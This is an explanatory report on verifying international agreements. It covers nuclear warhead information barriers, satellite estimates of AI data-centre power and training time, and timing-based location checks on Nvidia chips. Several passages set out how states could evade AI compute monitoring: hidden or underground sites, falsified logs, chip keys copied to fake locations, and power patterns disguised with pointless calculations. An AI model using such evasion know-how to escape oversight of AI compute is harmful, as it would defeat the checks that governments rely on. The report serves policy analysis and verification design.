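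An information barrier lets a machine analyze the spectrum without showing it to anyone. The host places the container in front of a detector inside a shielded enclosure. Electronics in the same enclosure record the radiation and compare it with an agreed standard. A separate component, the data barrier, lets only the outcome through to a display, which may be just a red and a green light. The shielding stops signals from leaving and prevents anyone outside from interfering with the measurement. Opening a door shuts the system down.

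The agreed standard can take two forms. Under the attribute method, the instrument checks a few properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether the plutonium exceeds a certain mass. The parties have to negotiate each threshold, and a measurement can take several hours. Under the template method, the instrument compares the object with a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. This takes minutes and needs only a simple detector, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

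Both methods face a conflict between certification, which assures the host that the instrument won't reveal secrets, and authentication, which assures the inspector that its result is real. The electronics could leak the spectrum through a malfunction or by design, and a hidden switch could turn on the green light whatever the detector measured. Both sides could learn a lot by taking the instrument apart, but the host can't let it leave once it has measured a real warhead. Alexander Glaser of Princeton said in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

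Glaser also tells of Russian inspectors in the United States in the early 2000s who saw only a green light and were not convinced. According to a post from the Lifeboat Foundation, one of them said the test proved the Americans had a green LED and a battery. The anecdote is secondhand, but it describes the inspectors' problem accurately.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the machine at Sarov

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a way for the Agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while its shape and composition were still secret. Thomas Shea, who ran the Agency's office for the initiative, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the three parties considered every available way of measuring the material and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore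 chose to compare the measurements with thresholds behind an information barrier, which would hide the raw data from inspectors.

They also settled for a narrower goal. The Agency would check that a container held a significant quantity of weapons-grade plutonium, but would not try to prove that the contents came from a warhead. The host country would manufacture the instruments used on its territory and certify that they could not be used for spying. That satisfied the host's security officials but prevented the Agency from using its normal methods of authentication, and Shea called authentication its most challenging task.

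*Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes how American specialists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation in August 2001. It checked six attributes, including the mass, age and symmetry of the plutonium. The mass threshold was 500 grams, because Washington had already disclosed that every American weapon core with plutonium in it contains at least that much. The operators first measured unclassified plutonium with the results in view, then switched to secure mode and measured a real weapon component. The Russians chose which unclassified samples the operators would measure again in secure mode, so that they could compare the lights with the results they had already seen. Afterwards they could question the designers and examine the equipment. There was a lot to examine, because the system ran on five computers.

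The initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical obstacle to an Agency mission. That was optimistic, since nobody had completed an authentication method that both the Agency and a host would accept. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the two countries had come close to a model agreement by late 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. They decided, as Shea put it years later, to "call it a success, and walk away", and no plutonium came under the scheme.

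Under a contract between American and Russian nuclear laboratories, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built an instrument called AVNG and demonstrated it in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that it tested for three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a mass above two kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material. The instrument showed its results with lights, and an extra screen displayed the measurements in open mode but not in secure mode.

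The Americans had to follow the test from a conference room outside the secure area, using a telephone line to the operators and a video they could view each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators at chosen moments to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. The instrument gave correct results for three plutonium sources, two of one kilogram and one of 3.5 kilograms, and for an "imitator" made of other radioactive materials. It shut down properly when the operators opened a door, pressed the emergency button or cut the power.

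These tricks authenticated the video but could not show whether the software treated secret objects differently from test objects. The two were easy to tell apart because grooves in the sides of the containers marked the contents as unclassified. On the third day the operators filled in a groove and measured a known source as though it were secret. The source was too light and had the wrong ratio, and the lights showed this correctly. If inspectors could mix disguised samples like this among real weapon parts, they would soon detect a machine that always showed green. In this test, however, the Russian operators filled the groove themselves and knew what was in the container.

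### Britain and Norway design a box together

Britain and Norway began their own project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain may not help it learn how to make them, so the partners could not exchange weapon secrets even if they trusted each other. Together they designed an information barrier, a modular, battery-powered unit made from commercially available parts. It checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes passed an agreed threshold. They tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, modified it to improve its accuracy, and tested it against standard samples in 2014.

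Norway and the United Kingdom also wrote the software for their device twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions performed the same analysis, but one used a high-level language that a compiler translates into machine code, and the other used assembly language, which corresponds closely to the processor's instructions. The two countries concluded that joint design can help both sides trust a device if they agree on everything from the data it collects to the details of its circuits. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the device as a research tool that would be challenging to deploy.

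In a 2010 role-playing exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at a facility of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. For security reasons, their hosts would not describe how the warhead container was built or share the building plans. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the host could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even a completely trustworthy detector would not have helped them much, since the host could have manipulated the room around it.

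### A processor too old to hide anything

Kütt and Glaser tried to make their instrument's electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer with a 6502 processor. The 6502 dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed it under high magnification and reconstructed its whole circuit. Kütt and Glaser argue that it can be trusted because a processor that weak has little room for a hidden program, and because it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a kind of arms inspection that nobody had yet devised.

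They added two circuit cards, with published designs, to connect the computer to a standard gamma-ray detector. The instrument uses the template method. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 256 energy channels and merges these into 12 broad bands. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in band i for the object and Tᵢ is the count in the same band for the template. The sum is small if the object matches and grows with every band that differs. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

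In the trial, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source behind it represented a fake. The scores for the two objects were clearly separate across 150 measurements of each. At the radiation levels the designers expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

The result shows that an old computer can do the calculation, but not that the method works on warheads, because the sources were small laboratory samples and the pass mark of 100 was arbitrary. The parties would have to negotiate a pass mark that allowed for differences in manufacture and age between warheads of one type. The added cards also use newer components, including the one that converts the detector's signal into numbers. Someone would still have to confirm that the processor in the box is a real 6502, perhaps by X-ray microscopy or by establishing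 its age. Open chip designs for AI monitors aim for similar assurance, but their circuits are much harder to check.

### A comparison that never records the secret

In 2014 Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a method that keeps the secret out of the instrument. It uses neutrons to compare an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and its detectors need no electronics. The detectors contain tiny superheated droplets, and a passing neutron can turn one into a visible bubble.

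If a beam of neutrons passed through a warhead onto a bank of such detectors, the bubbles would form a picture of the warhead's interior. To hide this picture, the host privately preloads each detector with bubbles. The number preloaded is an agreed total minus the count that a genuine warhead would produce at that position. If the agreed total is 5,000 and the warhead would add 1,200, the host preloads 3,800. After exposure to a genuine warhead, every detector shows about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture. Neutron counts fluctuate randomly, and the size of the fluctuation could reveal the hidden number, so the preloads must fluctuate in the same way.

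A dishonest host might prepare a set of detectors to match a dummy. To prevent this, the host hands over several sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the genuine warhead and which on the object under test. If there are two sets, one matched to the real warhead and the other to the dummy, the host has a one in two chance of escaping discovery. After five independent rounds, the chance is one in 32. The inspector learns only that the two objects match, unless the host cheats, in which case the measurements also reveal something about how the objects differ.

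The 2014 paper relied on computer simulation. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported a physical experiment in *Nature Communications*. They fired neutrons through patterns of aluminium and steel cubes onto preloaded bubble detectors. Matching patterns produced no image, and the detectors revealed substitutions. The team used no weapon material. The method compares objects without a computer, but it still depends on a first warhead whose origin gives inspectors good reason to believe it is real.

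### Choosing between identical devices

Random choice also helps with ordinary electronics. The host brings several identical instruments, and the inspectors pick one to measure the warhead and take others home to dismantle. The instrument that measured the warhead stays behind, so the ones that leave contain no secret data. In the British-Norwegian exercise of 2010, the host was to supply and operate the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to the UK government (2012).

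Choosing instruments at random gives the inspectors a strong advantage. Suppose the host brings ten instruments, and the inspectors use one and dismantle the other nine. If the host has altered one, it escapes examination only if the inspectors pick it for the measurement, a one in ten chance. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors will dismantle at least one of them. Swapping the roles helps with certification, because the host can then choose which of the inspectors' instruments to use and which to examine.

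However, the calculation holds only if the laboratory can recognise an alteration. If every copy contains the same hidden function because it came with a commercial chip, and nobody can find it, dismantling a hundred copies is no better than dismantling one. Random selection therefore works better for instruments as simple as the Apple than for modern chips. The inspectors must also keep the chosen instrument under seal or in sight until they use it, or the host can swap it.

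### How far the warhead parallel goes

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system for measuring warheads, and that distrust of the hardware and software had kept such measurements out of arms control. No later treaty appears to have changed this. States did use detectors under the INF Treaty, but without an information barrier and to settle a much cruder question.

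Measuring warheads was also easier than monitoring chips. The instrument stood beside the weapon for minutes or hours, and then the host took the weapon away. Because the instrument was never part of the weapon and could not switch it off, the worst outcome was a leaked secret or a false verdict. A single yes-or-no result was useful because a warhead stays the same from one day to the next. AI chips do different work every hour, so a monitor that watches for a forbidden training run has to keep checking for as long as the chips are running. It must also process far more data than a 1970s computer can handle.

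American and Russian laboratories cooperated more easily when neither had to accept the other's device. From 1994 to 2005, their scientists worked together on the safety and security of warheads and the protection of nuclear material. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and they shared techniques and procedures but not weapon designs. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in 1994. It ended in 1999, the year a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

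## Observing AI data centres from orbit

Inspectors needed a detector beside a warhead because warheads are small and kept indoors. AI chips are also kept indoors, but a large data centre draws as much electricity as a city and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Researchers outside government already monitor such sites using satellite images that anyone can buy, without asking the owners. Their work shows how far the satellite monitoring of 1972 could help check an agreement on AI.

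In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. It had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the capacity for computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The Abilene site will cover more than 450 football pitches and take a few thousand workers about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

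### What shows from outside

The analysts usually start with a rumour, a news story or a company announcement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that began with a report of Amazon data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. The analysts found freshly cleared land there, then buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. It has cooling units with fans around it or on its roof, rows of diesel generators beside it for emergency power, and a substation that connects it to the grid. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but its cables are still visible. Free pictures from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or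 less.

Satellite images can be used to check owners' claims about their data centres. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from 3 April, which shows unfinished foundations. The frame neared completion only around August, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site when the company had permission for 15. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

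Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows what analysts can learn about a Chinese site without local access. It follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Builders cleared three zones, but only two later had the cooling capacity that AI work requires. In June 2025, some of the first building's cooling fans left coloured smears in the picture, so the analysts judged that the building was running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in several places. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above the building's towers. By August three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts between them.

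Heat is another possible sign. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying working data centres with thermal satellites, and notes that the company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 metres. That is enough to compare the temperatures of neighbouring roofs, but too coarse to distinguish individual racks.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

Because almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, the size of the cooling system limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then calculates

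IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. The cooling capacity lies between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. For a company like Google, Epoch AI takes the facility's power at peak to be 1.2 times the IT power. The computers in that building could therefore draw between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

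The model has done well in the few cases its makers could test. Two estimates were nearly perfect, and others fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure. But the makers had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so these results somewhat overstate its accuracy. The makers expect four out of five estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. When the makers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

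A treaty inspectorate should also expect to do worse than Epoch AI has, because much of Epoch AI's information doesn't come from orbit. For Abilene it had six sources, including direct reports of the site's power capacity, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building. American companies need permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often put the applications online. Even the estimate for the Huawei campus uses a published figure for how full the area's server racks are. A government that wanted to hide something would presumably stop such publications first.

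### From megawatts to a training run

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* state their limit on training as a number of arithmetic operations, and two of them would forbid any run above 10²⁷. Abilene's estimated power can be turned into the time the site would need to reach that limit, on these assumptions:

- The site's IT power is 824 megawatts, and could be 1.4 times higher or lower.
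- Every accelerator (the AI chip itself) belongs to Nvidia's GB200 generation and has a rated power of 1,200 watts. The rest of the server, the network and other equipment raise this by a factor of 1.74, the ratio Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's specifications, to about 2,090 watts.
- Each accelerator performs at most 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the format that most large training runs use.
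- The run achieves between 25 and 50 percent of that peak, with 35 percent as the middle case, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.
- The whole site works on one run without interruption.

| | Slowest case | Middle case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (megawatts) | 589 | 824 | 1,154 |
| Accelerators | 282,000 | 395,000 | 552,000 |
| Peak operations per second | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
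| Share of peak achieved | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Time to 10²⁷ operations | 33 days | 17 days | 8 days |

The middle case is equivalent to about a million H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.02 million for the site.

Better pictures can narrow the power estimate, but the other assumptions depend on things inside the building. The Huawei campus gets about 480 H100-equivalents out of each megawatt and Abilene about 1,240, so an analyst who guessed the wrong chip could be off by a factor of 2.6 even with a perfect power figure. The last assumption, about how much of the site works on the run, is the weakest because operators often divide a site among many jobs and customers. If a tenth of Abilene worked on the run, it would take nearly six months.

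By the same calculation, a large site could quickly break a stricter rule. One of the other proposals sets its limit at 10²⁵ operations, which the whole of Abilene would reach in about four hours. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets it at 10²⁴, which would take about 24 minutes. Daily satellite images would show the same busy building before and after the violation.

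### What a picture of a busy building leaves out

Training a model and serving customers look alike from outside because accelerators give off heat in both cases. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a camera can show that a cooling fan is turning but not how fast, so images are better evidence of capacity than of power consumption. More exact power readings would help only a little. Scher and Thiergart think a chip's work would be hard to classify from its power use if a state were trying to disguise that work, for example by running pointless calculations to smooth out the power pattern. The cables between the chips would provide better evidence, but an inspector has to be in the building to tap them.

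Satellite images also can't show whose work a data centre is running. AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers, often under secret contracts, and Epoch AI sometimes can't establish who uses a site or how much of it they use.

Sensors outside the building also cannot tell one model from another, because two models can use the same amount of electricity in training and have very different capabilities. A government might want to confirm that a rival tested a model for its usefulness in making biological weapons before releasing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that checking most rules of this sort requires establishing which model, data and code a developer used, and then running tests on them.

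### Sorting the methods by whose help they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups according to whose cooperation each one requires. Later authors often start from this division.

National technical means, the first group, need little or no help from the suspected state. The term is borrowed from arms-control treaties and stretched to cover whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as well as remote sensing. A satellite photograph is legal, and its target can do little about it. Whistleblowers run personal risks, and a rival's electricity records are available only through espionage or the utility's cooperation. Like the satellites of 1972, these methods don't need a treaty, but several of them are closer to ordinary spying.

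The second group depends on inspectors being allowed to visit data centres to count chips and read activity logs, chip factories to estimate output, and AI developers to interview staff and review code. The third depends on chips that report their own location or send an alert when someone uses them in a forbidden way. The countries that make advanced chips would have to agree to build in these functions, and the millions of chips already sold would lack them.

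Wasil and colleagues also name a way around each method. A state could put a data centre underground, pipe its heat into a lake or place it inside a power station, where its electricity use would not stand out. It could buy chips through shell companies or make its own. Inspectors might read falsified logs, and an owner might alter a chip so that it reports a false location. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that some can detect what others miss, but this works only if the methods fail for different reasons. A state that builds underground, makes its own chips and swears a small staff to secrecy has weakened most of the methods in the first group at once.

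Trade and purchasing records are most useful where satellites are weak, because they track chips rather than buildings. If a country imported far more chips than its declared sites could use, that would be suspicious wherever the chips ended up. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The records are less useful against a country that makes its own chips, as China does at Huawei, although foreign governments can still track the machines and memory that country imports.

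### Sites that nobody has declared

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many below 100 megawatts, so the gap comes mostly from limited scope and effort rather than concealment. Still, it shows how much an organised search using commercial satellite images and public documents can miss, even when few owners are hiding their sites.

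Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site a more thorough search could find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about ten megawatts and needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that size.

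They acknowledge that this boundary rests on a single study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above ten megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. But recognising a data centre in a given image is easier than finding one in a whole country, where the program would also flag factories and someone would have to check each one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are suited to finding data centres from scratch. Large data centres can also be hard to recognise. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power.

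Larger sites could go undetected if a state deliberately concealed them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They use trade evidence to set an upper limit. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and most of the rest could probably be traced too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Some of the more exotic hiding places, such as the seabed, may prove impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could build there at the scale that training requires and whether heat, sound or pictures would reveal the site.

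Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit it is meant to evade. At the 35 percent efficiency assumed for Abilene, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four and a half years to reach 10²⁷ operations, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. They would reach 10²⁵ in 17 days and 10²⁴ in 40 hours. A hidden site ten times larger would reach 10²⁷ in five and a half months. Satellites could therefore guard adequately against secret sites under a 10²⁷ limit, at least if the owner has not taken great trouble to hide them, but poorly under a 10²⁴ limit.

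Even the loosest limit is less safe if a developer can split one training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training to let groups of about 5,000 chips contribute to a large run, each too small for satellites to work well. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a supplement. They propose six independent layers of checks, which are functions in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

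### Which promises could satellites check?

Satellites would be well suited to monitoring an agreement between two governments to declare every data centre above 100 megawatts and announce new ones before construction. Each side would know from the declarations where to point its cameras, and if a site takes two years to build, there would be plenty of time to notice that it had not been declared. Each side would reveal little that the other could not already photograph. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding a promise not to interfere with monitoring, like those in the nuclear treaties. A cap on the size of new sites could be monitored in the same way.

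The declarations would not restrain anyone, as critics usually object, but a cap on capacity would indirectly restrain use, since a smaller site needs longer to train the same model. The cap would limit the computing power available to hospitals, offices and ordinary customers too, and both countries are investing heavily to expand that supply. A cap would also leave a loophole like the one in SALT I, which limited launchers but not warheads, because AI companies could install more efficient chips in buildings that look the same from above.

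If a data centre is allowed to keep running, checking a limit on what its chips do, rather than on how many there are, requires access to the inside of the building. A ban on large training runs while the chatbots stay online is one example. Satellites could partly check a government's promise to switch off a named site, since still fans and a cold roof over several months would be good evidence that it had done so. But a small part of the site could keep working with little sign outside, and a tenth of Abilene could reach 10²⁵ operations in under two days. The owner could also move the accelerators by lorry and install them elsewhere, which nobody could have done with a missile silo.

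Verification will probably come to rely even more on inside access. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, smaller sites begin to matter each time more efficient training methods force governments to lower a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would already require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers.

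## Location checks on Nvidia chips and China's backdoor accusation

An owner can move AI chips out of a building that satellites watch, but a location check tracks the chip itself. American officials and lawmakers want such checks because smugglers have taken Nvidia's best chips to China, where US export rules forbid their sale. In July 2025 a Chinese regulator treated the idea as a threat and summoned Nvidia over chips it suspected a foreign power could track and switch off.

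### How a chip shows where it is

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and no message on the cable can go faster, so the time a reply takes limits how far away the sender can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with help from Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Suppose Nvidia has sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia.

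1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which should be a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its circuits and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the matching public key. If it is valid, the reply came from that particular chip.
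4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the two messages could have covered:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Kuala Lumpur, is almost 1,900 kilometres from the city, and a round trip along a perfectly straight cable would take 19 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds is therefore not in China.

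The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables don't run straight, network equipment delays messages and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. But the landmark should not subtract the delays, because an owner who sped up the signing or the network could then hide some extra distance. Without the subtraction, delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

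An owner might still reply faster than fibre allows by sending the challenge through a chain of microwave towers, since radio travels through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious inspector would assume that speed, so a ten-millisecond round trip would put the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, which still excludes Hainan.

Near a border, the method needs much quicker replies. A ten-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi could come from Guangzhou, about 800 kilometres away in southern China. The border is less than 200 kilometres from Hanoi, and a chip might take longer to sign its reply than light takes to travel there and back. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres they check. The IAPS researchers estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration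 on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google rents out, so the real cost could be lower. Satellite navigation would not work because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

### What the delay cannot show

A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because network congestion also delays messages. A missing reply is ambiguous too, since a chip in a warehouse or repair shop doesn't reply, and neither does one in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection. If one chip stops replying, the monitoring side can only ask the buyer, but if a thousand chips from the same shipment stop in the same week, it has good reason to send an inspector. The checks also have to be frequent, because an aircraft can carry a rack of chips from Malaysia to China in an afternoon, and a buyer who moved chips just after a yearly check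 would have months before the next one.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a cluster in Malaysia over the internet and train a model on it, and every chip will pass the check. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department addressed this with a separate rule in November 2026, which requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

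The method depends on keeping each chip's private key secret. If an owner could copy the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Malaysia could sign the replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, a relay in Malaysia would not help, because the challenge would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, which adds delay. Copying a key probably means opening the package and probing the circuits. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to do this for each chip. A flaw in the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would be far more serious if it exposed the keys of a whole product line.

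Whoever creates or certifies a chip's key could forge evidence that the chip was somewhere it never was, which worries the monitored side. Simmons faced the same problem with seismic stations and gave each party a separate signing channel. However, a chip whose certificates all lead back to Nvidia has only one such channel.

### From a bill to a condition of sale

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer disputed this. The Financial Times had found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through South-East Asian ports in three months, and the New York Times had found traders openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. According to Grunewald, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, and they are then relabelled and sent on to China. Some shipments hold a handful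 of chips and others 10,000.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would have required security mechanisms on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

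Two industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, urged the House to reconsider the tracking requirements, calling them "burdensome" and asking for a feasibility review. Critics of the timetable said that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But location checks may not need a new design. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks and funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. The IAPS researchers thought that Nvidia could introduce the checks in as little as six months, with a firmware update costing less than $1 million. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking was technically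 feasible.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's premises would count. Rehman reads this as letting the department choose from about four options, including a location check. The bill could therefore become law without adding any new function to a chip. Rehman objects that the audits need not be unannounced, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

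In December 2025, before Congress had acted, Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World. Customers would choose whether to install it. In a public post, Nvidia described it as a service for monitoring the health of chips, which could read data from the chips but not change their settings.

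The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. According to Nvidia, a small program on the customer's server checks the chip's identity by having it measure its own configuration and sign the measurements with a certificate that leads back to Nvidia. The program sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. Nvidia does not explain how the service would establish location. It describes customers grouping their machines by the site where they enrol them, but that information is reliable only if customers report the site accurately.

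The signed check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips but cannot run the signed check on them. The H20 and H200, the chips Washington has licensed for China, are both Hopper chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software, which was optional a year earlier, will let them show the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, audits them. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's world count, which also includes other companies' chips.

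Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December showed why Nvidia had come under pressure. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), but denied that the company had knowingly allowed it. Nvidia had stopped selling to one company, Megaspeed, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. Blocked inspections are the strongest practical argument for checking chips' locations remotely.

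On the day of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final package. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which keeps the choice the committee's text gave the Commerce Department.

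### The H20 accusation

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its performance to satisfy American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain what the agency called backdoor safety risks in the H20. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded supporting documents and cited proposals in Congress to track exported chips.

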